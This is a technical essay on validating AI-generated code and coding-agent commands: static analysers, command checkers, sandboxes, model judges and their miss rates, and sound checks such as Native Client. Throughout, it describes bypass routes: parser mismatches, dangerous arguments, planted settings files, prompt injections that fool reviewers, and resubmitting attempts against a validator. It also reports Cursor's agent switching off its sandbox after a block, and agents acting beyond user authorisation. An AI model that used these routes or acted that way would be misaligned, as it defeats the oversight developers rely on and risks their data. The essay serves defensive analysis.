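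These two detectors needed careful tuning to keep the number of alerts manageable. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) cites false-alarm rates of 15–30% for existing PyPI tools and more than 4,000 false alerts a week, which leads some organisations to loosen the tools' settings or switch them off.

### The figures for Meta's CodeShield

CodeShield, Meta's static analyser for model-written code, is fast enough to run while a user waits. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes its two layers, which both use Semgrep rules and text patterns. The first takes about 60 milliseconds and handles roughly 90% of inputs on its own. It passes anything suspicious to the second, which takes around 300 milliseconds.

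*Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) reports a precision of 96% and a recall of 79% for Meta's Insecure Code Detector, which means the tool missed about a fifth of the insecure code in the test sample. Both figures are far better than Semgrep and Bandit achieved on SecEvalPlus. Meta's researchers labelled 50 model-written pieces of code per language by hand and compared the labels with the tool's verdicts. The study used models such as Llama 2 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old.

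The test cases also came from the detector. Bhatt and colleagues ran it on open-source code to find insecure lines, then asked models to write code for the same purpose. Weaknesses that the detector had no rule for were therefore unlikely to appear in the tests, much as with RiskyPy. The 79% is best understood as recall on the kinds of weakness the detector covers. The detector is designed to find insecure practices, such as a risky way of copying text, whether or not anyone could exploit them in that program.

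Chennabasappa and colleagues acknowledge that CodeShield "is not comprehensive" and may miss weaknesses that depend on context. They also list the execution of malicious code among the risks that future versions should cover. Nobody has measured how well CodeShield protects a developer against a generated program that deletes files.

### The effect of repeated attempts

In one example in *LlamaFirewall*, a coding agent copies an insecure database query from a web page. CodeShield rejects it, and the agent revises the code until it passes. *LlamaFirewall* concludes that "unsafe code never lands". That can't be right, because a check with 79% recall misses about a fifth of unsafe code, and repeated attempts can make the problem worse.

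Researchers who test coding models use a related measure called pass@k, which *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (2025) defines as the probability that at least one of *k* generated programs passes a set of tests. For an attacker, the test is the validator. If each harmful program has an independent probability *p* of getting through, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

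$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

If a validator stops 95% of harmful programs, the probability *p* that a given one gets past it is 0.05. The probability that at least one gets past is then 40% in ten attempts and 92% in 50. At CodeShield's 79% recall, *p* would be 0.21, and the probability for ten attempts would be 91%.

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, and they often aren't. If a model always produces the same program for the same prompt, a rule-based analyser returns the same result each time, so repeated attempts add nothing. The smaller Qwen model behaved this way when Lunghi and colleagues ran it without randomness.

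The 5% may also be an average over very different cases. Suppose there are twenty kinds of harmful program, and the validator always misses one kind and always catches the other nineteen. An attacker who picks one kind at random and keeps trying it still has only a 5% chance of success after 50 attempts. An attacker who tries a different kind each time will find the one the validator misses sooner than the formula predicts.

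If rejection messages name the broken rule, *p* also rises as the attempts go on.

By contrast, a model that makes honest mistakes writes some secure programs. If it generates independent programs until one passes and then runs it, that program is as likely to be insecure as any other accepted program. For DeepSeek on SecEvalPlus, that probability would still be about 61.5%.

Limiting the number of attempts works only if the developer can count them. Bandit, Semgrep's free edition and CodeShield are available to anyone, so an attacker can test programs against them on their own computer and submit only one that passes. The remaining obstacle is getting the model to reproduce that program.

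## Why can an approved command still do harm?

The analysers missed code that was unsafe as written. A command can also do harm after a check that was right about every word of it, because the effect depends on more than the text. Let *s* be the text, *I* the program that interprets it, and σ the state of the machine when the text runs, including its files, settings and installed programs. If *P* is the set of effects that the policy permits, a validator *v* is sound only if

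$$v(s) = \text{True} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{Eff}_I(s, \sigma) \in P.$$

`validate_code` receives *s* and has no information about σ.

The problem is easy to see in coding agents, which write shell commands as well as programs. A shell, such as Bash or PowerShell, turns a line of text into instructions to start other programs. Suppose the developer of the sales application maintains it with such an agent. Approving every command by hand is tedious, so the agent has a checker that lets commands on a safe list run and asks the developer about the rest. In *ParseGap*, Li (2026) counted 171 public advisories from July 2025 to October 2026 about ways to bypass these checks. Ten mainstream products account for 58 of them, and one open-source agent, OpenClaw, accounts for the other 113.

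### The checker and the shell can read a command differently

Suppose the developer writes a clean-up step that may delete any file except `sales.csv`:

```python
name = "old sales.csv"
if name != "sales.csv":
    subprocess.run("rm " + name, shell=True)
```

The check treats `old sales.csv` as one file name, and the policy allows the application to delete that file. But the shell receives the line `rm old sales.csv` and splits it at the spaces, so it tries to delete two files, `old` and `sales.csv`. The company loses its sales table even though no attacker was involved.

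In all eight coding agents that Li studied, the checker parses the command with its own parser and, if it approves, passes the original string to a shell, which parses it again. This design is weak because the two parsers can disagree about quotation marks, special characters or where one command ends and the next begins.

OpenAI's Codex CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, interpreted one PowerShell token differently from PowerShell, so it classed some commands that write files as safe. According to OpenAI's advisory, published as MITRE's *CVE-2026-19591* (2026), an attack also required Codex to follow instructions in a repository (a project folder with its history) that the attacker had prepared. The write then had to succeed, and Codex had to load the altered settings later. The file sandbox stayed on, and OpenAI fixed the flaw in version 0.131.0.

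Other vendors have made similar mistakes. Before version 1.0.93, parsing errors in Anthropic's Claude Code let some commands past its read-only check, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025). Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-45061* (2025) records that the AI code editor Cursor asked for approval when a suspicious file path used forward slashes but not when it used backslashes, which Windows also accepts.

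To find such disagreements systematically, Li ran each test command through the vendor's unmodified checker and, separately, through Bash in an isolated container, recording which programs started and which files changed. A case counted as a violation only if the checker allowed the command and Bash then did something the policy forbids, so malformed commands that did nothing were not counted. Li found 17 distinct causes, seven of which were parser disagreements. One of these was a defect in tree-sitter-bash, an open-source parser that several agents use, and it hid a second command from both Mistral Vibe and Gemini CLI. Using an established parser doesn't prevent disagreements if the shell uses a different one. Li reported the defects to the vendors only on 22 November 2026, so they have had little time to confirm or dispute them.

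The standard remedy is to start the program directly with a list of arguments and leave out the shell:

```python
subprocess.run(["rm", name])
```

Now `rm` receives one argument that contains a space, and deletes the right file. This works well when the developer writes the command. But a model usually writes a whole line, often with features that only a shell provides, such as wildcards or redirecting output to a file. Something still has to turn that line into lists of arguments.

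According to OpenAI's *Rules*, Codex splits a script into separate commands and checks each one only if the script contains nothing but plain words joined by any of four operators. If the script contains a wildcard, a variable or a redirection, Codex treats the entire script as one call to the shell, so a rule that allows `git add` no longer applies to a `git add` inside it. *CARE* (2026) describes another command checker, which takes a similar approach to text that its parser can't handle, and blocks the command if it also contains a high-risk word. The checker's parsers for different shells still disagreed about how to group the arguments of some package installation commands.

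Li's own tool, ShellPlan, parses a restricted subset of Bash and starts the resulting programs itself, instead of passing the text to a shell to parse again. It allowed none of 4,174 harmful test commands. In a trial with ten models, attacks succeeded in 0 of 90 runs, compared with 62 of 90 without protection. The models also completed fewer harmless tasks, 74 of 100 instead of 93, because ShellPlan referred commands outside its subset to a person. Most of that loss came from the smaller models, and the six frontier models completed 56 of their 60 tasks. Li both designed the tool and assembled the attacks, so the two zeros are weaker evidence than if an outside team had tried and failed to get past it.

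### Arguments can change what a command does

Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, has a command called `git show` that displays a recorded change. Here are two ways to use it:

```
git show
git show --output=sales.csv
```

The first command prints the latest change on the screen. The second writes the same text to `sales.csv`, replacing the sales table. A checker can parse both correctly and still wrongly approve the second if it looks only at the first two words.

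An approved command can still do harm if the check ignores its arguments. Codex CLI's list of safe commands included `git show` and three other Git commands by name, whatever their arguments, according to *WS-2026-0013* (2026), an entry in Mend.io's vulnerability database. Some arguments make Git write files or start a different program. Codex no longer automatically approves Git commands with options that write files, override Git's settings or delete branches, according to the commit message in OpenAI's *codex-rs* (2026), dated 2 February. The change reached users in version 0.95.0.

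OpenAI had already fixed the same kind of error for the search program ripgrep, but that fix did not cover Git. Before version 0.9.0, Codex automatically approved ripgrep even with options that can start other programs, as OSV's *CVE-2025-54558* (2025) records. Nine months after the Git repair, Li tested 55 commands that do harm through a utility's ordinary, documented behaviour. The eight agents' checkers each allowed some of them, from 9 to 47.

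The remedy is to check a command's arguments as well as its name, preferably against an allowlist of options. Someone has to write that list for each tool and revise it when the tool changes. Codex also lets developers add their own rules, which match the beginning of the argument list. A rule that allows `["git", "show"]` matches any command that starts with those two words.

In Codex, a mistaken rule of this kind can do more than skip a prompt, because "allow" also makes the command run outside the sandbox, according to OpenAI's documentation. When Li ran the same 55 commands inside Codex's read-only sandbox, none changed a file. A developer who writes an "allow" rule just to see fewer prompts may be giving up a protection that would have worked.

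Software can compile a list of a tool's options automatically, but the list shows which options exist, not which are safe. The verifier in *Look Before You Leap* (2026) extracts each tool's options from its help pages, uses Bash to check the syntax, and confirms that the program is installed. On 9,930 commands for 482 tools, it caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly rejected 10.0% of the valid ones. The syntax and installation checks alone caught half of the invalid commands. They rejected no valid ones, partly because the syntax check uses Bash's own parser. A command counts as invalid here if it is malformed, or if the program or option doesn't exist. The `--output` option exists, so the second `git show` command passes.

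### The machine can change between the check and the run

Suppose the sales application saves each program that `validate_code` accepts in a shared folder and runs it from there as a script every morning. A program's first line is `import pandas`, which the validator allows. Python searches the script's own folder for a module before it searches the installed libraries. If a colleague later saves some practice exercises in that folder as `pandas.py`, the approved line runs the exercises and the manager gets no chart, even though the program hasn't changed since it was approved.

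An approved command can still do harm if something it depends on changes between the check and the run. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. If the application keeps the program in memory and passes the same string to `exec`, nobody can swap the program itself, but its libraries, its data and the machine's settings can still change.

Coding agents depend on a lot of state that can change. In Cursor before version 2.3, an agent could alter environment variables (named settings that programs read when they start) without approval, and so change what a trusted command did, according to Mondoo's *CVE-2026-22708*. OSV's *CVE-2025-55345* describes how Codex CLI, when restricted to writing in one folder, followed symbolic links out of it. A symbolic link is a folder entry that redirects to another location, so a path that appears to be inside the folder can lead outside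 it.

An approval can also remain in force after the approved item has changed. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-31702* reports that before Cursor version 1.3, an attacker with access to a project's files could replace an approved connection to an outside tool with a different command without triggering a new prompt. A later case involved Docker Sandboxes, which isolates coding agents in small virtual machines. The isolation did not fail, but PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk* reports that changes to a third-party agent kit could send a developer's credentials to destinations the developer had never authorised, again without fresh approval. Docker released a fix on 30 November 2026.

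The remedy is to tie approval to exact contents. When someone approves a file, the application can compute a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the file does), then recompute it immediately before using the file and check that the two match. Developers do this for packages and plugins by pinning them, which means recording the exact version they reviewed.

Pinning a plugin to one version fails if the software doesn't verify what it received. Researchers at the security company AIR found that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested a plugin's pinned version without checking that they had received it (Help Net Security, *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched*, 2026). An attacker who controlled the plugin's repository could substitute other code while the pin appeared intact. Automatic updates repeated the unchecked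 download in the background, so users who had already installed a reviewed plugin were also at risk. Anthropic and OpenAI released fixes. As of 18 September, Microsoft had not, and Google had chosen to retire Gemini CLI.

### Packages that nobody has published yet

Pinning a package keeps a bad first choice in place, such as a package name that the model invented. Suppose the agent proposes installing `quarterly-charts`, which nobody has published, and an attacker registers the name a week later. Checking that the package exists doesn't prevent the attack, because the check rejects the name only until the attacker publishes a package under it.

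Spracklen and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often models invent package names. They had 16 models generate 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code and found that 19.7% of the packages the code relied on did not exist. The average was at least 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The team then reran prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. In 43% of cases the same name came back every time, so an attacker has some basis for choosing which names to register. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may invent fewer names.

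The simplest protection for the sales application is to install a fixed set of packages in advance and prevent generated programs from installing others. A coding agent can't work under that rule for long, because adding libraries is part of its job. The developer then has to judge each new package name, ideally by checking who publishes the package and how long it has existed.

### Another program can run a file later

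Suppose the developer asks the agent to keep the sales charts up to date. The agent writes a small settings file for the code editor, with a task that rebuilds the charts whenever someone opens the project. The agent is allowed to write text files inside the project, so its checker and sandbox both allow this one. When the developer opens the project the next morning, the editor reads the file and runs the task's command with the developer's full access. This command only rebuilds charts, but it came from the model and runs outside every restriction on the model.

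Pillar Security published seven findings in July 2026, several of which follow this route. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, cover Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity. They write that in almost every case the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run, load or treat as safe. Four of the seven clearly fit that description:

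| Product | What the agent could write | What ran it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Settings for commands that run when the agent finishes a turn | Cursor | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Cursor for macOS | The project's copy of the Python interpreter | The editor's Python extension | Fixed in 3.1.2 |
| Cursor | Git settings in a folder with an unexpected name | The editor's Git extension | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
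| Antigravity | A task file for the editor | The editor | Downgraded by Google |

The public NVD records *CVE-2026-48124* and *CVE-2026-73217* support the first two rows. The remaining findings are the `git show` allowlist, a macOS sandbox profile that relied on a blocklist, and access to Docker's background service, which runs outside the sandbox and can do work the agent can't.

Google rated its two findings as hard to exploit, because a developer would first have to fall for social engineering or trust a malicious repository. It had not patched either when The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* appeared. That requirement does limit the attacks, but developers open other people's repositories all the time. Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI* also lists an instruction hidden in a software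 dependency as a way in, and few developers read their dependencies. Pillar has a reason to stress the importance of these handoffs because it sells a product that monitors them, but the vendors' fixes show that the flaws were real.

Sometimes the trusted program is the coding agent's own software. Codex automatically collected information about a Git repository, and a setting inside the repository could make Git start a helper program during that step. The helper ran outside the sandbox and without a prompt, according to Debian's *CVE-2026-19592*. The model didn't have to write anything, so no check on its output could have prevented this.

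The fix belongs in the program that is about to execute the file. Cohen and colleagues recommend that such helpers run under the same restrictions as the agent, and that the system record which files the agent wrote. This is difficult because editors, extensions and build tools come from many developers, most of whom assumed that a person had written the project's settings. An agent's vendor can require approval before the agent edits known settings files, but this is a blocklist of file names. The third row of the table describes what happened when Git's settings were in a folder with a different name.

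### What a person can add by approving

A developer who approves commands has some of the same blind spots as a checker. They see the command before it runs, may recognise `git show` and skim the rest, and can't tell whether a file will change an hour later. But they know what the task was, and may wonder why making a chart requires editing Git's settings.

That advantage depends on attention, and agents demand a lot of it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that Codex's default mode requires frequent approval, and they introduce an option that hands the decision to a second model. Some products show a broader prompt once, asking whether the developer trusts the whole project folder. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026), Anthropic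 and Microsoft cited this prompt when they declined Forever Security's reports of flaws that let a local file read the rest of the disk. Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research, replied that the tools are unusable without that trust, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'". He had an interest in the dispute and offered no measurements, but a prompt that people must accept before they can work does little to separate safe projects from dangerous ones.

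In another of Forever Security's tests, a harmless-looking button on a web page hid a command for the agent. Cursor's agent asked to run the command, which the developer could approve with a single keypress. When the sandbox blocked the command, the agent switched the sandbox off and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so. The attack didn't work every time. Cursor released a fix on 1 October.

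A careful reader can still approve the wrong thing if the screen doesn't show what the computer will run. In 2021, Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson described a way to create this mismatch in *Trojan Source*. Unicode, the standard for representing text, includes invisible control characters that change the direction of writing for documents that mix English with Arabic or Hebrew. In a comment or a string, these characters can make an editor display parts of a line in a different order from the one the compiler reads. A reviewer might then see a security check that the compiler treats as part of a comment.

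Rust's compiler has rejected direction controls in comments and strings by default since version 1.56.1, and the C compiler GCC has warned about unclosed ones since version 12. GitHub displays a warning on files that contain them, and Visual Studio Code highlights them. Python accepts them in comments and strings, so the sales application can't rely on the interpreter to reject them. The trick doesn't fool `validate_code`, because `ast.parse` reads the characters in the same order as the interpreter does. But if a colleague will review the script before putting it on the website, the developer should add a rule that rejects direction controls. The rule would also reject some legitimate programs that contain Arabic or Hebrew text. For those programs, the application could instead display each control character as a visible code.

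## Can a second model judge whether code is safe to run?

A second language model can read the manager's question as well as the generated program, so it can consider what the program is for. Suppose a program emails the customer list to an outside address. That is appropriate if the manager asked the application to send the list to the company's accountants, but not if the manager asked which region grew fastest. `validate_code` receives the same code in both cases and has to give the same answer, while a model acting as a judge can accept the program in the first case and reject it in the second.

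A judge can also consider several steps together. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes a judge that decides which of a coding agent's actions may run without asking the user. Anthropic instructs the judge to assess what an action does. For example, if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the judge should evaluate the script's contents and not just the command that starts it.

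The policy that a second model applies is much less definite than a list of forbidden names. Codex's policy covers destructive actions with "significant risk of irreversible damage", according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. Overwriting a chart that takes ten minutes to rebuild may or may not count. Nobody can prove that a judge is sound for a policy this vague, so developers have to rely on measured error rates.

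The verdict may also change from one run to the next. Lunghi and colleagues found in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* that the models they used through online services were not deterministic even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. An attacker could therefore resubmit a rejected program unchanged and might get it accepted.

### How Claude Code's judge works

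Anthropic built auto mode because users were approving 93% of permission prompts, and many had probably stopped reading them. In this mode, the agent can read and search files freely. It can also edit files inside the project without the judge's review, because the developer can review those edits in the version history. These files include project settings, which an editor may run later. Most other actions go to the judge, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere.

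The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the actions the agent is trying to take. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't influence the verdict, and removes tool outputs because injected instructions usually arrive in them. As a result, if a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the judge can't check whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it.

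Anthropic also tried adding the explanations and outputs to the judge's input, which made the judge worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. Given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

The judge works in two stages. A quick yes-or-no filter leans towards blocking, and the model then reasons at length about anything the filter blocked. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But the second stage lets through some dangerous actions that the filter had blocked. In a set of 52 real cases where Claude had overstepped, adding the second stage raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%.

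The 17% is imprecise because it is based on only 52 actions. It corresponds to about nine of them, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of actions, so it is probably an average over several runs in which some verdicts changed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. A user might write "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes), and the judge would treat this as permission to overwrite the recorded history. The judge therefore failed mostly at weighing context, and the ability to do that is the main reason to use a judge instead of fixed rules.

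### How Codex's reviewer works

With Auto-review, Codex works in a sandbox, and a second model reviews only the actions that need permission to go beyond it. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720.

This reviewer receives more than Claude Code's judge, including the agent's messages and relevant tool outputs, though not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also make read-only checks. It could therefore find out where a job number came from, but it also reads text that an attacker may have planted in a tool's output.

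Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. If the users were right every time, that suggests a false-positive rate of 0.9%. But some users may have approved dangerous requests without reading them, so a few of the reviewer's refusals may have been correct.

On synthetic prompt injections, the reviewer caught 99.3% of attempts to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. It caught 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional misses were not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. The lower figure is more relevant to the sales application, because losing or corrupting the sales table is one of the main things the developer wants to prevent.

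Claude Code and Codex both limit repeated attempts. Claude Code stops the agent and turns to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. OpenAI says in its documentation that Auto-review is "not a deterministic security guarantee", and its testers found ways to mislead the reviewer.

### Miss rates from under 1% to 81%

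Two more sources give miss rates for Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test by Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI safety, and a study in which a research vendor replaced one permission prompt per session with a dangerous command. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test based on four routine maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches. The test varied how specific the request was and how much damage a mistake could do.

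| Product | Harmful cases in the test | Missed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 52 real actions beyond what the user authorised | 17% | Anthropic |
| Claude Code | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% | Anthropic |
| Claude Code | 1,053 dangerous commands in the study | 11.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Code | Apollo's synthetic attacks, after improvements | 7% | Anthropic |
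| Claude Code | 142 harmful actions in the stress test | 81.0% | BestHub |
| Codex | Synthetic actions beyond what the user authorised | 9.7% | Trębacz and colleagues |
| Codex | Synthetic injections, three categories | 0.7% | Trębacz and colleagues |
| Codex | Synthetic injections, all categories | 9.8% | Trębacz and colleagues |

As with static analysers, the choice of test cases accounts for much of the range. In the stress test, 93 of the 253 actions never reached the judge, because auto mode exempts some kinds of action. These exemptions explain only part of the 81% miss rate, which was still 70.3% among the actions the judge did examine. A Claude model labelled the actions, with some human verification, so the result also depends on that model's judgement.

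A model with a high miss rate may still catch more dangerous commands than human reviewers do. In Anthropic's study, 1,053 paid testers blocked only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic also published the study to support a change to its product. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

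Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, made 720 attempts at prompt injection against three recent Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. This result gives little information about the judge, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded when the same models ran without auto mode, so the judge had few attacks left to stop. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is a more useful case, because the success rate fell from 19.03% with full access to 5.83% with Auto-review. That reduction reflects the sandbox as well as the reviewer, and OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

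### Experts disagree about what is secure

All these rates depend on the cases being labelled correctly. Lunghi and colleagues tested how reliable such labels are when they checked the model judge they had used for the RiskyPy benchmark. Two software engineers, with seven and eight years of experience, independently labelled 50 generated programs. Like the judge, they counted a program as secure if it contained no vulnerability that someone could exploit in the context of the task.

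The two engineers agreed on only 33 of the 50 programs. The judge agreed with one engineer on 74% of the programs and with the other on 72%. Of the 33 programs the engineers agreed on, the judge gave the same label to 28 (about 85%).

The judge agreed with each engineer more often than they agreed with each other, but this doesn't mean it was more accurate. One engineer called 30 programs secure and the other called 17 secure. They disagreed on 17 programs, and in 15 of those the stricter engineer saw a vulnerability where the other didn't. The judge sided with each engineer in about half of these disagreements, so its standard seems to lie between theirs. It also disagreed with both of them on five other programs.

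The published counts are enough to work out how each engineer would score as a validator. The lenient one called 20 programs insecure and the strict one 33, with 18 in common. If the strict engineer's labels are the truth, the lenient engineer has

$$\text{recall} = \frac{18}{33} \approx 55\%, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{18}{20} = 90\%.$$

If we take the lenient engineer's labels as the truth, the strict engineer has a recall of 90% and a precision of 55%, even though neither engineer's judgement changed between the two calculations. A judge's recall of 80% on labels like these therefore means little unless we know how strict the labellers were, and a difference of a few points between two judges may mean nothing.

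"Secure" here partly reflects a person's view of which attacks are realistic and how much risk is acceptable. A narrower question should leave less room for such differences. In TaintP2X, experts and the model agreed closely on whether particular paths to a dangerous function were exploitable. The developer of the sales application could ask the judge "Does this program change any file other than the chart?" instead of "Is this program safe?" The judge could still get the answer wrong, but people could check it more easily.

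### Two checks can miss the same program

Suppose the sales application uses both a static analyser that misses 20% of unsafe programs and a judge that misses 10%. It runs a program only if both accept it. The share of unsafe programs that get through is

$$\Pr(\text{both miss}) = \Pr(\text{analyser misses}) \times \Pr(\text{judge misses} \mid \text{analyser misses}).$$

Suppose the analyser misses 200 of 1,000 unsafe programs and the judge misses 100. If their errors are independent, the judge misses 10% of the 200 programs the analyser let through, so 20 programs, or 2% of the total, get past both. But the same programs may be hard for both. If all 100 programs the judge misses are among the analyser's 200, then 10% of the total get past both, and adding the analyser stops none of the unsafe programs the judge would have accepted. The joint miss rate could also be below 2% if the judge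 is especially good at catching what the analyser misses.

The vendor's study reports how two checks, auto mode and human testers, performed on the same 1,053 commands. Auto mode missed 116, and the testers caught only 6 of those, so both checks missed 110, or 10.4% of the total. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed about 100. The testers were less likely to block a command that auto mode missed (5.2%) than one it blocked (14.6%).

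Two language models can also fail together because the same text can mislead both. Suppose a customer writes in a comment that the finance team has approved sending the table to an outside address. The model that writes the code may act on this claim and write code to export the table. If the judge's input also includes the comment, the judge may treat the claim as evidence of permission and approve the program.

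Choosing a judge from another company may not solve this. In July 2026, the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, reported that text planted in third-party code could make Claude Code and Codex run an attacker's program while reviewing that code in their automatic modes. ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against* adds that the same material worked unchanged on all four models tested. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, the researchers informed Anthropic and OpenAI, although the work fell outside their disclosure policies. Neither company had replied to ITPro before publication. Anthropic's August announcement describes other prompt injection tests but doesn't mention this finding.

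Withholding the attacker's text from the judge makes the two models' errors more independent. Claude Code does this by removing tool outputs. The sales application could give its judge the manager's question and the program, but not the table's rows. It could also strip comments from the program, since Python ignores them. The attacker's text could still influence the judge through the program itself, because it may have shaped the code, including its strings and variable names. Anthropic acknowledges that an injection that takes over the agent may also get past the judge.

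A static analyser is useful alongside a judge because persuasive text doesn't affect the analyser. A comment about the finance team's approval doesn't change whether a Semgrep rule matches. Both could still miss a program that lacks a permission check, so the developer should measure the judge's recall on unsafe programs that the analyser accepts.

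## When does a check before execution give a guarantee?

An analyser and a model judge used together still miss some unsafe programs, and someone has to estimate what share they miss. A sound check misses none, but it rejects some good programs. Several widely used systems rely on sound checks. Their designers made the checking possible by restricting what a program may contain, and they chose policies much narrower than "harmless".

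### A language with nothing to call

Python's `ast.literal_eval` takes text and returns the value it describes, provided the text is a literal: a number, a string, `True`, `False`, `None`, or a list, tuple, set or dictionary of such values. Suppose the sales application asks the model for chart settings instead of a program:

```python
settings = ast.literal_eval("{'group_by': 'region', 'top': 5}")
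```

The function returns a dictionary, and the developer's own code draws the chart. If the model replied with `open('sales.csv')`, the function would raise an error, because it accepts no variable names or function calls. With no permitted names, the reply can't reach any other code, whereas an allowlist that includes pandas is safe only if everything a program can reach through pandas is safe.

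The grammar that `ast.literal_eval` accepts includes plus and minus signs because Python needs them for negative and complex numbers (Coghlan, 2017, *ast.literal_eval supports non-literals in Python 3*). At the time, the function also did ordinary subtraction, so it evaluated the unquoted date `2017-10-10` to 1997. Python 3.7 stopped this. The old behaviour could have put a wrong date on a chart, but it did not break the function's only guarantee, that it won't run code contained in the input.

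That promise doesn't cover memory or time. Storchaka (2018), in *Stack overflow when parse long expression to AST*, reported that an expression with 200,000 additions crashed the interpreter, and argued that the documentation should call the function unsafe. Python's *ast* documentation now warns that even a fairly small input can exhaust memory or use excessive processor time, and advises against using the function on untrusted data. It also says the older description, "safe", was misleading because nobody had defined the word. The sales application could still run `literal_eval` on a model's reply in a separate process with limits on memory and time.

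### How Native Client makes machine code checkable

Chart settings can't express an analysis that the developer didn't anticipate, but Google's Native Client gave a guarantee for programs that can compute anything. It let web pages run compiled x86 machine code, which most desktop processors execute directly, inside the browser. *Native Client* (Yee, Sehr and colleagues, 2009) describes a validator that inspects this code before it runs. The validator enforces three rules without trying to work out what the program computes: the program must stay within its own region of memory, use no forbidden instructions and contact the rest of the system only through fixed entry points.

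Checking machine code before it runs is difficult on x86, because instructions vary in length up to 15 bytes and the processor can start reading at any byte. If a program jumps into the middle of an instruction, the processor can read the same bytes as different instructions. A validator that reads from the first byte could therefore approve one sequence while the processor runs another, much as a command checker and a shell can read the same line differently. Greg Morrisett, who worked on a solution with Stephen McCamant, told The Register (2011) that checking every possible reading was infeasible, so they forced the instructions into a fixed alignment.

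The validator works as follows:

1. It reads the instructions in order from the first byte and records where each one starts. It rejects the program if it finds a forbidden instruction, such as a direct call to the operating system.
2. It divides the code into blocks of 32 bytes and rejects any instruction that crosses from one block into the next.
3. It checks every direct jump, which has its target written in the code. The target must be a recorded start.
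4. It checks every computed jump, which takes its target from a register (a storage slot in the processor) while the program runs. Immediately before the jump, in the same block, there must be an instruction that rounds the target down to a multiple of 32. No direct jump may skip this rounding.

Rounding a target *t* down to a multiple of 32 gives 32⌊*t*/32⌋, so 1,000 becomes 992. No instruction crosses a block boundary, so an instruction must start at 992, and the validator has already checked it.

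Let *S* be the set of recorded starts, and let *a* → *b* mean that the processor can go from the instruction at *a* to the one at *b*. Yee and colleagues prove that

$$a \in S \ \text{and}\ a \to b \;\Rightarrow\; b \in S.$$

The processor can reach *b* in only three ways. It can continue to the next instruction, which the first step recorded; follow a direct jump, which the third step checked; or follow a computed jump, which lands on a block boundary. A program that starts in *S* therefore never runs an instruction that the validator didn't inspect. The hardware confines the program's reads and writes to its own region, and the operating system makes the code read-only, so it can't change after the check.

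Native Client rejects nearly all ordinary compiled programs, including harmless ones, because they ignore the block boundaries and use the standard return instruction, which the validator forbids. It also rejects programs that modify their own machine code. Developers had to recompile with a modified compiler, but nobody had to trust that compiler, because the validator checked its output. The restrictions slowed a standard set of benchmarks by about 5% on average and 13% at worst, and two of the 16 programs grew by more than half. Adapting an 11,000-line video decoder took about 20 extra lines of code.

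An accepted program can still run forever, compute the wrong answer, or exploit a bug in the trusted software behind the entry points. The proof covers only ordinary jumps, so the system shuts a program down if the hardware raises an exception, such as an arithmetic fault. The proof also assumes that the processor works as documented. During testing, the team found evidence of processor defects that could freeze a machine until someone switched the power off. They couldn't reproduce the problem after restricting the prefixes that can modify an instruction.

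### WebAssembly checks types in a single pass

In May 2017, Google announced that it would phase out Native Client in most of Chrome in favour of WebAssembly, a standard low-level instruction format that all major browsers run. WebAssembly's designers could define a new format instead of restricting x86 code, so they made it impossible to write a jump into the middle of an instruction.

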